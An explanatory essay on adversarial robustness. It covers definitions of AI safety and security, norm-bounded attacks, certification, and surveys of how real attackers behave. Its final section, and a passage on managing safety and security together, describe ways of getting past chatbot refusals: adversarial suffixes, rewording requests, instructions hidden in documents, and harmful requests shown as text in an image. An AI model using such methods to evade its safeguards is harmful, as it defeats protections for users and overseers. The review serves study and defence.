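| Microsoft, natural adversarial example | No | No |
| NIST, evasion | Yes | Altered input, with no numerical limit |
| AI Act, Article 15(4), errors and faults | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15(5), adversarial examples | Yes | No |
| MITRE, CWE-1039 | Not in the short description, but the explanation assumes attackers | No |

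The categories differ mainly in intent. No text in the table uses a norm ball, so a certificate that a model withstands changes of up to 8/255 would not by itself show that a system meets any of these definitions of security.

The word "robustness" is less reliable because sources use it differently. Nolte and colleagues interpret robustness in Article 15 as concerning accidents. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for the ability to withstand attacks, as does *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) in its discussion of Article 15. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) covers both, as "adversarial" and "non-adversarial" robustness. If a contract asks only for a "robust" classifier, the supplier could therefore prepare it for accidental conditions such as fog while the customer expects protection from attackers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the Act's definition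 is still insufficiently specified, even with technical standards in preparation.

### The case for managing both together

Qi and colleagues accept that safety and security start from different threat models, but they think anyone managing AI risks must deal with both. One reason is that an attack can cause the harm that safety engineers are trying to prevent. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and this works fairly well when people ask plainly. But people determined to misuse a chatbot will try other wordings until one gets past the training, so the safety measure needs security measures to protect it.

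Qi and colleagues also warn that a team concerned only with accidents or only with attacks will misjudge measures that help with the other. A security team may dismiss a cheap safeguard because a skilled attacker can bypass it, even if it prevents many accidents. Invisible marks in AI-generated pictures, for example, can help ordinary users recognise such pictures, although somebody who wants to remove the marks may well succeed. Qi and colleagues would judge such a measure separately in each setting, so that its failure against attackers doesn't lead a team to overlook its value against accidents.

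Security can also be neglected in favor of safety, as happened with medical devices. US manufacturers already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress passed legislation on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues see signs of the same neglect in AI. In Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language models, they found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and none of the five concerned attacks on the models. A word count is weak evidence, because a report can discuss attacks as a safety issue, but they also say that such reports seldom systematically examine how vulnerable models are to attack.

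Trade-offs are a stronger reason to manage attacks and accidents together. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and a team responsible only for attacks has little reason to count the extra accidents. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* similarly criticises government work that covers only misuse, comparing it to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

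These arguments are stronger reasons not to ignore accidents than reasons to list them as vulnerabilities. A hospital could give its fire inspector and its security guards separate tasks and still have one manager decide whether to lock an emergency exit. Qi and colleagues themselves want clear definitions of safety and security, partly because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both, which could cause misunderstandings in international negotiations.

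### Cases that don't fit

An unaltered photograph is hard to classify if an attacker chooses it. In the Microsoft taxonomy, it is a natural adversarial example, and therefore unintentional, because nobody changed it. But if a thief holds a print of it up to a camera to mislead the system, it also meets the definition of a physical adversarial example. This is the main difficulty with dividing failures by intent, since an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, a method called a test set attack.

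Motives can also be mixed. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations and began to produce offensive messages after users fed it offensive material. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify this as a poisoning attack, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from. Qi and colleagues use Tay to illustrate a grey area, in which casual users give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or amusement.

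The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15(5) raises a further problem. Someone who uploads a doctored photograph of a damaged car to their own insurer's website has permission to use the site. They count as unauthorised only if the word refers to the attempt to manipulate the system rather than to access to it.

Sometimes nobody knows whether there was an attacker. If a car misreads a sign with a torn sticker on it, the sticker could be an attack, an advertisement or a child's prank, and a court deciding who is responsible may need to know which.

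## Does robustness to small perturbations protect against anything else?

Developers worried about attackers and accidents would like one defence against both, and training on small worst-case changes to inputs is a heavily studied candidate. Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness inside a norm ball doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against those attacks too. If they are right, developers can use norm-bounded tests to identify insecure models, but not to confirm that a model is secure.

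### When an attacker can use an error inside the ball

The second claim follows from a short argument, provided one condition holds. Write B for the norm ball around an input x, and A for the set of inputs that an attacker can submit in place of x. If A contains the whole of B, the attacker can submit any error that lies in B. In symbols, if B ⊆ A, then

max L(f(x′), y) over x′ in A ≥ max L(f(x′), y) over x′ in B,

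because extra options can't lower a maximum. Gilmer and colleagues use the same reasoning to spot faulty experiments. A more powerful attacker can always copy a weaker one, so if a defence seems to do better against the more powerful attacker, the experimenters have probably missed some errors. This has happened in papers that report higher accuracy against attackers who accept any wrong label than against attackers who need a particular one.

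Allowing an attacker more kinds of changes can't raise a model's accuracy, but it may lower it to zero. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies 75.28% of images correctly when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Against an attacker who knows the model equally well and can make those changes and others, its accuracy can't exceed 75.28% but might be 0%.

The condition fails if the attacker can't produce every point in the ball. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers often implicitly assume that attackers control the model's inputs directly, for example by setting pixel values. But a malware detector may receive only a list of features that other software has extracted from the program, so the attacker has to change the program to change the list.

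Suppose one feature records whether a program uses any outside software libraries, and another records whether it uses a particular one for opening network connections. A spying program has both features. If a researcher switches only the first from "yes" to "no", the new feature list is at an l0 distance of 1 from the original, and the detector may classify it as harmless. A norm-bounded test would count this as a failure. But no program can use a network library while using no libraries, so no attacker can submit a program with that feature list. If all the detector's errors in the ball are of this kind, malware authors can't exploit them.

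Malware authors also have many options outside the ball of small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues note that some already write viruses that encrypt their own contents and vary the routine that decrypts them. The ball and the attacker's action space overlap, but neither contains the other, so neither passing nor failing a test inside the ball shows whether real attacks would work.

Even an error that the attacker can reach may not help them, as when face recognition software mistakes an intruder for another stranger who has no access either. So "almost certainly" is a judgement about typical systems. It is most convincing when attackers upload digital images, since they can set every pixel exactly. It is less convincing when a thief shows a phone a printed picture, because the camera and the lighting will disturb any fine pattern before it reaches the model.

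### Attacks that leave the ball

The evidence for the first claim, that robustness inside the ball is not enough, is more direct. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model for MNIST handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried to break the model under its original rules, which allow changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and none had succeeded by July 2018. Gilmer and colleagues changed the rules to require that the digit stay readable, just as the harasser has to keep a victim recognisable.

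Their program treated every pixel within two steps of a bright pixel as part of the digit and left it unchanged. It could change all the other pixels by any amount. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. A larger ε would not have helped, because a ball big enough to include these images would also include images of other digits.

Another attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the model's parameters, design or training data, and it took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

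Gilmer and colleagues were not surprised, since the defence was built for changes of up to 0.3, and other researchers had already fooled it with small changes in other norms. The model appears to treat each pixel as either black or white, which probably explains much of the result. This cancels small changes but doesn't help when an attacker turns a black pixel fully white. The result shows that a model can resist norm-bounded attacks well and still have no resistance to an attack that a person with a drawing program could carry out, but it comes from one unusual model on an easy dataset, so we can't infer how often such failures occur.

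Some changes that a person would hardly notice are also far outside the ball. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) discusses two CIFAR-10 photographs that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted slightly. A classifier mistook the dog in one for a cat and the horse in the other for a truck. The rotations and shifts altered at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture. The l2 distances were at least 15.83, and the largest single change in each picture was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Sharif and colleagues, the best defences against norm-bounded attacks fail against such rotations and shifts.

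Training on perturbations inside a norm ball sometimes helps against other attacks too. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) describes a 2019 study by Kang and colleagues of two other kinds of worst-case change, elastic warping and JPEG compression damage. Models trained inside a norm ball could resist both better than ordinary models, but not in every case, and sometimes the training made a model more vulnerable to another kind of change. Developers therefore have to test each kind of attack rather than assume that protection carries over.

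### Small changes that alter what people see

Sharif and colleagues also studied the opposite problem, images that are close in lp distance but look different to people. They ran three online studies, one for each of the common norms, with 399 people in the United States. Each participant saw 25 small images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a model, and a third saw images altered to fool both the model and people. The changes were the same size, or nearly so, in both altered sets. The models were ones that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained.

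| Norm and dataset | Size of change | People's accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited 75 digit images by hand, changing as few pixels as possible until both the model and a person would read a different digit. For the photographs, an algorithm made the altered image look less like the original while keeping the distance between the two within the limit.

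These limits are large. An l-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose the l2 limit of 6 themselves because they found no accepted value, and they acknowledge that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues' later study at 8/255 suggests that a lower limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since about 7% of their attacked images no longer showed the original object clearly.

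The images altered only to fool the model support Carlini and colleagues' second claim. People still read most of them correctly, so an attacker who has to preserve the content could have used them. The images that fooled both people and the model show that part of the ball can be outside that attacker's action space. If a model made errors only there, the harasser could not use them, because the victim would no longer be recognisable.

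A model can also be too robust. Suppose a model kept its answer through every change up to the size of the hand edits, which altered about 35 pixels on average. It would read the original digit in all 75 edited images, although for each image most participants read a different digit. Its answers would be wrong by ordinary standards but perfect under the rules of the norm-bounded game. Someone could exploit this by turning a 4 into a 9 with a few strokes, knowing that the model would still read a 4. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) is about this conflict between ignoring changes that don't matter and noticing those that do.

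### Training against several attacks at once

If training on one kind of attack protects mainly against that kind, developers could train on several. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) generated one attack of every kind for each training image, then trained the model either on all of them or only on the one with the highest loss. Training on all of them lowers the average error across attacks. Training on the one with the highest loss is designed for defending against an attacker who can pick whichever attack works best on each image. Tramèr and Boneh consider error against such an attacker the more natural measure for security.

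Tramèr and Boneh's models, trained on a mix of attacks, gained some resistance to every attack in the mix, but usually made 5 to 10% more errors than models trained and tested on a single kind. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a later comparison, suggests that some of the reported accuracies may be too high, because Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points.

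The worst case was MNIST, where a single model trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks kept only about 50% accuracy, even though researchers had already built separate models that resisted each type well. This was partly due to gradient masking. The model had learned to resist l-infinity attacks and to disrupt the gradients that the l1 and l2 attacks followed. It seemed robust in all three norms until Tramèr and Boneh used gradient-free attacks, which reduced its accuracy to 52%.

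They also proved that some conflicts are unavoidable, at least for a simple artificial task. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η times the label. For example, suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02. One weak feature is nearly useless by itself, but the sum of all 10,000 has an average of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 97.7% of the time.

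One attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04 (an l-infinity limit). Another may change any features as long as the changes add up to no more than 2 (an l1 limit). The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers against each attacker.

| The classifier uses | No attack | l-infinity attack | l1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

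The l1 attacker can use its whole budget to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but the same budget only lowers the sum from 200 to 198. The l-infinity attacker can hardly move the strong feature, but it can shift the sum by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, from 200 to −200. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier here can have an average error below 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always answering +1.

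A similar theorem covers l-infinity changes combined with rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to one of N positions. If a classifier ignores those positions and relies on the weak features, the l-infinity attack succeeds. If it relies on the strong feature, the attacker can hide that feature among the others. When N is large, the average error is again close to 50% or higher. Tramèr and Boneh warn that real data are much more complicated and that such theorems do not necessarily mean attacks are inevitable in practice. Real photographs may contain features that resist both attacks, whereas the artificial task is designed to have none.

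Attackers can also combine methods, for example by adding half the permitted noise and rotating the image by half the permitted angle. For a linear classifier, combining changes in two lp norms is no stronger than using either alone. Combining l-infinity noise with rotations and shifts can be strictly stronger than either, and the networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on real images behaved in the same way. A model that withstands every attack on a list may therefore fail against a combination of them.

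### Noise, fog and low contrast

Accidental changes are usually far outside the ball as well. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C by applying computer-generated corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast to the CIFAR-10 test set, each at five levels of severity. In 2019 Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one on these images.

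| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the benchmark, without Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Shot noise, a kind of grain | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Contrast, average | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Contrast, most severe level | 85.7% | 55.3% |
| Fog, average | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Fog, most severe level | 76.6% | 44.2% |

The average rose by 4.6 percentage points, so adversarial training did protect against something other than attacks. But it made the network much worse in fog and low contrast. A carmaker who looked only at the average would choose the adversarially trained network for its camera system, which would then get more than half its decisions wrong in the thickest fog.

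Results also differ between datasets. Mądry and colleagues' digit model handles noise worse than an ordinary model does. In strong Gaussian noise it scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary model. In pepper noise, which completely corrupts scattered pixels, it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. It did better than the ordinary model only when the researchers warped the digits at random.

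In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation based on frequency. Noise contains more fine, high-frequency detail than natural images do, and many kinds of blur remove or change such detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect the gradual, low-frequency changes in brightness. On this explanation, adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend on gradual changes, which would make it more robust to noise and many kinds of blur but less robust to fog and reduced contrast.

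They tested this by adding noise of a fixed size at different frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. At high frequencies the adversarially trained network did far better. They also put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network that had no adversarial training. The filter lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast and raised it in noise and blur, which is the same pattern that adversarial training produces.

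However, frequency does not explain everything. Training a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog reduced its accuracy in the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues had more success with AutoAugment, which trains a network on many different image transformations. It improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions, including those on which adversarial training had lowered accuracy on average. For someone concerned mainly with accidental corruption, training on varied images was a better choice than adversarial training.

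Two years later, Kireev and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted images depends heavily on the size of the perturbations used in training. Earlier studies had mostly tested existing robust models, but Kireev and colleagues trained new ones with different values of ε. On CIFAR-10-C, their ordinary network got 74.5% right. Training with the usual ε of 8/255 lowered this slightly to 73.8%, but an ε of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%. The best network trained with l2 perturbations reached 83.4%.

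They attribute this to the fact that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. A large ε lowers it so much that accuracy on corrupted images falls too. With a small ε of 1/255, accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. The network's confidence also matched its accuracy on corrupted images more closely, with an average gap of 10.8 percentage points instead of 16.6. The model that best resists norm-bounded attacks is therefore not the one that best handles accidental corruption, and a developer who wants both has to prioritize one or compromise.

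The slight loss at 8/255 conflicts with the gain Ford and colleagues measured. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to a smaller network and different training settings. Accuracy in fog and low contrast fell in both studies, even with the smaller ε. The benefit was also much smaller on larger photographs. On images from 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy under corruption rose from 47.5% to at most 48.4%.

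When Kireev and colleagues added random noise to half of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy on the corrupted test images reached 85.0%, slightly more than with adversarial training. The comparison favours noise, because some of the test corruptions are themselves noise, but it is still a reason to doubt that developers need to train a model on worst-case changes to prepare it for accidental ones.

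All these corruptions are artificial, and computer-generated fog may differ from real fog in ways that matter. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Taori and colleagues, who found that progress on artificial corruptions doesn't necessarily carry over to natural changes in the data, such as photographs from a new source. They also cite a 2021 case in which training that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur in photographs. A better score on CIFAR-10-C therefore doesn't guarantee better performance in real conditions.

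These experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used much smaller models than the pretrained networks that have since reached high accuracy on ImageNet-A. They show that norm-bounded training can help with one kind of accident and harm performance on another, but the exact percentages apply only to the networks of that time.

### What a certificate adds

A certificate proves that the model's answer stays the same throughout a ball, so even a better attack can't change the answer inside it. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the ball. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that such certificates can even make systems less secure.

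Part of their argument concerns what a certificate measures. Randomised smoothing, a common way of producing one, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. The certified l2 radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of the shares of the two most frequent answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the half-space formula. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 99% and 1%, the radius is 1.16.

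The formula for a certificate does not include the correct label. Cullen and colleagues imagine a useless classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer 75% of the time. It would earn a certificate for every input. If an attacker has pushed an image well into the wrong class, that wrong answer can also be certified. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes, but calculating it requires true labels. A system in use doesn't have them, so its operator can't tell whether a certified answer is correct.

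Certificates also depend on the norm. Cullen and colleagues show that if an lp certificate has radius r and the input has n values, the certificate covers lq changes only up to

r · min(n^(1/q − 1/p), 1).

An l2 certificate of radius r also covers any l-infinity perturbation of up to r/√n, where n is the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 0.021 per value, or about 5.3/255, which is less than the usual test of 8/255. The rotated and shifted photographs that Sharif and colleagues discuss were at l2 distances of at least 15.83 from the originals, more than 13 times the certified radius.

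A certificate can even help an attacker who can see it, because the attacker can skip perturbations within the certified radius and search for errors only beyond it. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see certificates. They worry more broadly that people who hear that a model has a "guarantee" will stop looking for other weaknesses. In their view, certified guarantees may currently provide more "security theater" than security.

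They raise and answer two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this, but think the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other measures, which may do more harm than the certificate does good. The second is that certification research is for specialists, who can leave ease of use and wider adoption until later. They reply that managers and customers also make decisions based on these claims and may not understand their limits. Both answers depend on predictions about how people will behave, which the paper does not test.

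A stronger reply is that the operator can sometimes know that an attack did not change the model's answer. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the altered input has a certified radius larger than ε, then the original input is inside the certified ball and the model would have given it the same answer. Cullen and colleagues agree, and object only that the answer may still be wrong, which is true of any classifier even without an attacker. Any remaining mistake is one the model would have made anyway, and developers can estimate how often that happens from ordinary test data.

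This reply works only if something confines the attacker to the ball, which a system's designers can sometimes arrange. Suppose a factory's control software reads ten temperature sensors and rejects any reading that differs by more than half a degree from a trusted backup. An attacker who tampers with the sensors can then submit only readings in an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the backup values, and a certificate of that size for the backup readings covers all of them. A website that accepts photographs from the public has no such check, so people can upload pictures they have rotated, cropped or drawn lines across.

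## Do real attackers use gradients or small perturbations?

Most robustness tests assume an attacker who computes gradients and stays inside a norm ball. A website that accepts uploads can't make attackers do either, so it matters what they do when nobody restricts them. They might also do only one of these, for example by making small changes without using gradients.

### Spam, phishing and a contest

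In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) present three cases from security practice. The team came from two universities and three companies, including Meta.

Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The outermost layer checks for automated behaviour, the next for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for activity unlike that of ordinary users. Only the last layer examines the content of a post, using the kind of deep learning model that researchers usually attack. Blocked spammers don't learn which layer stopped them, and the same post can get different responses at different times. An attacker who submitted thousands of slightly different images to learn about the content model would probably be blocked by the outermost layer, because that looks automated. These defences explain why such an attack would be difficult, but they aren't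 evidence of what spammers have tried.

The evidence about how attackers behave comes from phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company's detector uses several image classifiers to examine screenshots of web pages, for example to recognise logos. Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages imitating the 40 sites that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector had passed 9,174 pages to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. Two members of the team went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then worked out what had probably confused the detector. Some pages used several tricks.

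| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires a gradient. Many also involve large changes, since the victim only has to believe that the page is genuine. Cropping or stretching a logo moves most of its pixels, and if the logo is missing, there is no distance from the original to measure.

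Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, since they would have to ask whoever made a page to be certain how it was made. The sample also includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss any attack that the detector misclassified with high confidence. And the reviewers judged screenshots by eye, so they could have overlooked a pattern too faint to see. The study shows that simple tricks are common, but it is weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

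In the remaining case, a 2021 contest, contestants had to rewrite the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors rated every page as probably harmless, while each page still looked the same in a browser. They could see only the detectors' output probabilities. Four teams succeeded on all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build their own copy of the detectors, which takes many queries. When they saw that a rival had needed only a few hundred, they relied on their detailed knowledge of web code instead.

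Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries it uses. The winners used the fewest queries, but it took two people until the last day of the 42-day contest, while the third-placed contestant finished alone on day 12. The norm-bounded definition also tends to treat invisible changes and small changes as the same thing. In this contest, viewers could not see any change to the page, but the rules did not limit how much of the code the contestants rewrote.

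Published research is quite different from these cases. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% tested on images, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs.

### What practitioners have seen

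Reports of attacks on machine learning are scarce. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Companies may prefer not to disclose attacks, so anonymous surveys can reveal more.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only three described something like an adversarial example. One said that job applicants "spam to optimize their strategy", and the other two reported image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which they doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Many of the other answers were vague or concerned ordinary security problems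 such as stolen computing power. Elsewhere in the survey, one participant described users who systematically searched for a spam filter's errors by hand, trying different comments to find what triggered it and sharing the results with others.

The survey can't show how common attacks are, because its participants were not a random sample and could report only the attacks they noticed. A phisher's blurred logo is easy to notice, but a model's error on an image with a faint pattern would look like an ordinary mistake.

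Gilmer and colleagues found Twitter users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a popular phone app that tells users whether a photograph contains a hot dog and is fairly accurate on ordinary pictures. The photographs that fooled it included ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The granola bar and the traffic cone were ordinary, unaltered objects. The people who posted the photographs presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning, and they had no access to the model's parameters or training data. They were joking and had nothing to gain. The examples show that finding errors can be easy, but not how many attempts it took, because people tend to post their successes and not their failures.

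Gilmer and colleagues also cite video pirates, who have hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos to get past YouTube's copyright checks. These pirates did have something to gain, and they too made a large, obvious change.

### Access to real systems

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and tried to attack them. They concluded that most relevant attackers can't make small, precise changes to a model's input and have no reason to limit themselves to them. They thought unsophisticated attacks were more likely and just as hard to defend against. Many of the weaknesses they found came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them. Even with full knowledge of the software and the models, attackers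 rarely succeeded on the first try.

In his 2021 slides *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini judges attacks by whether they involve new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model, and suggests content filters, malware detectors and ad-blockers as targets. People trying to get past a content filter can submit only a limited number of queries and don't know the model's design or how the site processes images. Malware authors get almost no queries and don't know which features the detector extracts. Carlini adds that for malware "Lp perturbations don't matter", but he does not say this about content filters, perhaps because someone posting a banned picture may want it to stay recognisable. Advertisers trying to get past an ad-blocker may have better access, because they can install it on their own computers and test it in private.

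In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) report a larger survey of 271 practitioners about what outsiders could see and change in their systems. The assumptions behind all six attacks they studied, including adversarial examples, held for some systems. But researchers often assumed attackers had more access than they do in practice. In particular, many attacks on models whose internals are hidden need more queries than real systems would allow. Some need only a few, so these attacks are still a threat.

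The same survey found that industrial datasets often have fewer features than those in research. The effect of small perturbations depends on how many values an attacker can change. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, cutting the features from 784 to 20 would reduce the shift from 7.84 to 0.2. Small changes to a table of 20 numbers may therefore be less dangerous than results on images suggest, although an attacker could still change one of those numbers by a lot.

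### When a gradient is worth the trouble

Apruzzese and colleagues think costs explain much of the difference between research and practice. They want every threat model to include an estimate of what an attack would cost the attacker, including skilled labour, and what the attacker would gain. The defender can use this to judge how likely the attack is, then weigh that likelihood and the potential damage when deciding whether a defence is worth paying for. They also note that the attacker's gain may differ from the defender's loss.

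A simple version of the attacker's calculation is

expected profit = p · G − c,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a phishing page that gets past the detector earns $100. Blurring the logo costs $1 and works 20% of the time, so the expected profit is $19. A gradient-based attack works 90% of the time but takes $80 of expert labour, which leaves $10. A phisher who wants the most profit from each page will blur the logo, even though the gradient-based attack is far more likely to succeed.

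Today's attacks may be a poor guide to future ones, because simple attacks may be common only because they still work. In the same example, if the company improves its detector so that blurring works only 5% of the time, the expected profit from blurring falls to $4 and the gradient-based attack becomes the better choice. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in the future.

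Costs can also fall. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than computing an adversarial example. Once such a tool exists, other criminals could use it without understanding gradients, and the cost per page might drop from $80 to almost nothing. Berlin still considers adversarial examples a low priority, because many attacks that are more common already get past detectors.

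### Assuming that the attacker knows the system

Critics of this reasoning also object that defenders should not rely on an attacker's ignorance. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the secret key. In machine learning, this means testing a defence against an attacker who has the model's parameters, which employees can leak, thieves can copy and some companies publish.

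Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers can legitimately assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. They also see value in defences against attackers who know less, because companies have limited budgets and such attackers are a likely threat. That is reasonable for a company choosing what to fix this month. But a defence that works only while the model stays secret may fail suddenly, and the company may not find out that the secret has leaked.

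Attackers may not need the secret, because they can train a substitute model on similar data, compute gradients on it and submit the resulting inputs to the real system. This sometimes works because different models often make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also make the comparison with a secret key imperfect, since a company can replace a leaked key, but a retrained model may share many errors with the old one. If a system returns scores, attackers can also estimate a gradient from how the scores change as they alter the input, although this takes many queries.

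Kerckhoffs's principle and substitute models concern what attackers know or can compute, so they don't give attackers a reason to make small changes. A phisher with a perfect copy of the detector could use it to test cropped and stretched logos. These replies therefore support testing with gradients more than they support limiting the tests to a norm ball.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that the field has taken these worst-case assumptions too far. They say researchers assume attackers can have almost any access, but expect a defence to be nearly perfect and part of the model. All 31 defences against altered inputs in a widely used IBM software library either modify the model or filter its inputs. A real company can also restrict accounts, monitor queries and investigate suspicious behaviour.

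Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on a hospital's system for detecting improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open a particular record and makes other requests to disguise that request. The attack assumes full access to the detection model, which Eykholt and colleagues think only the hospital's IT staff would have. It also requires a log of who else has opened which records. With the whole log, the attack hid the target request 77% of the time and the disguising requests 100%. With only part of the log, the rates were 70% and 25%.

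Even the partial version of the attack required 24,749 requests, about 30% of a week's log. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140. Attackers could get the rest from someone in IT, but that person could probably bypass the detector altogether. One example can't show that most published attacks are this unrealistic, though Eykholt and colleagues say they chose it as typical.

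One proposed defense is to watch for reconnaissance, the queries that attackers send while learning about a model. Existing attacks send queries that look very different from normal use, and Eykholt and colleagues report that simple checks can stop some attacks before they start. These checks are less useful against attackers who use substitute models, because most of the search happens on the attacker's own computer, and they can't help at all if the attacker has a copy of the model. But Evtimov and colleagues found that even fully informed attackers usually need several attempts, so a company could still make the attack harder by locking users out after a few suspicious inputs.

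### Attacks on language models

Text has no natural norm for bounding a perturbation. Deleting "not" from "do not share this password" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while translating the sentence changes every word and preserves it. A request to a chatbot also usually has no original text to compare it with. Rando and colleagues noted that researchers rarely limit what an attacker may type. Attacks on language models therefore fit the attacker-designed definition much better than the norm-bounded one.

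Some automated attacks use a language model's gradients to choose a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when the string is added to a request. Researchers call these strings "adversarial suffixes". They don't have to be close to any other text, so "adversarial" here mostly reflects how researchers find them. Other attacks are requests that people write by hand, or instructions hidden in a document or web page that a model will read while doing another task.

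*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's team for testing AI systems. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. Hand-written attacks circulate much more widely on internet forums than adversarial suffixes do. In one test, a model that interprets images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same requests appeared as visible text in an image.

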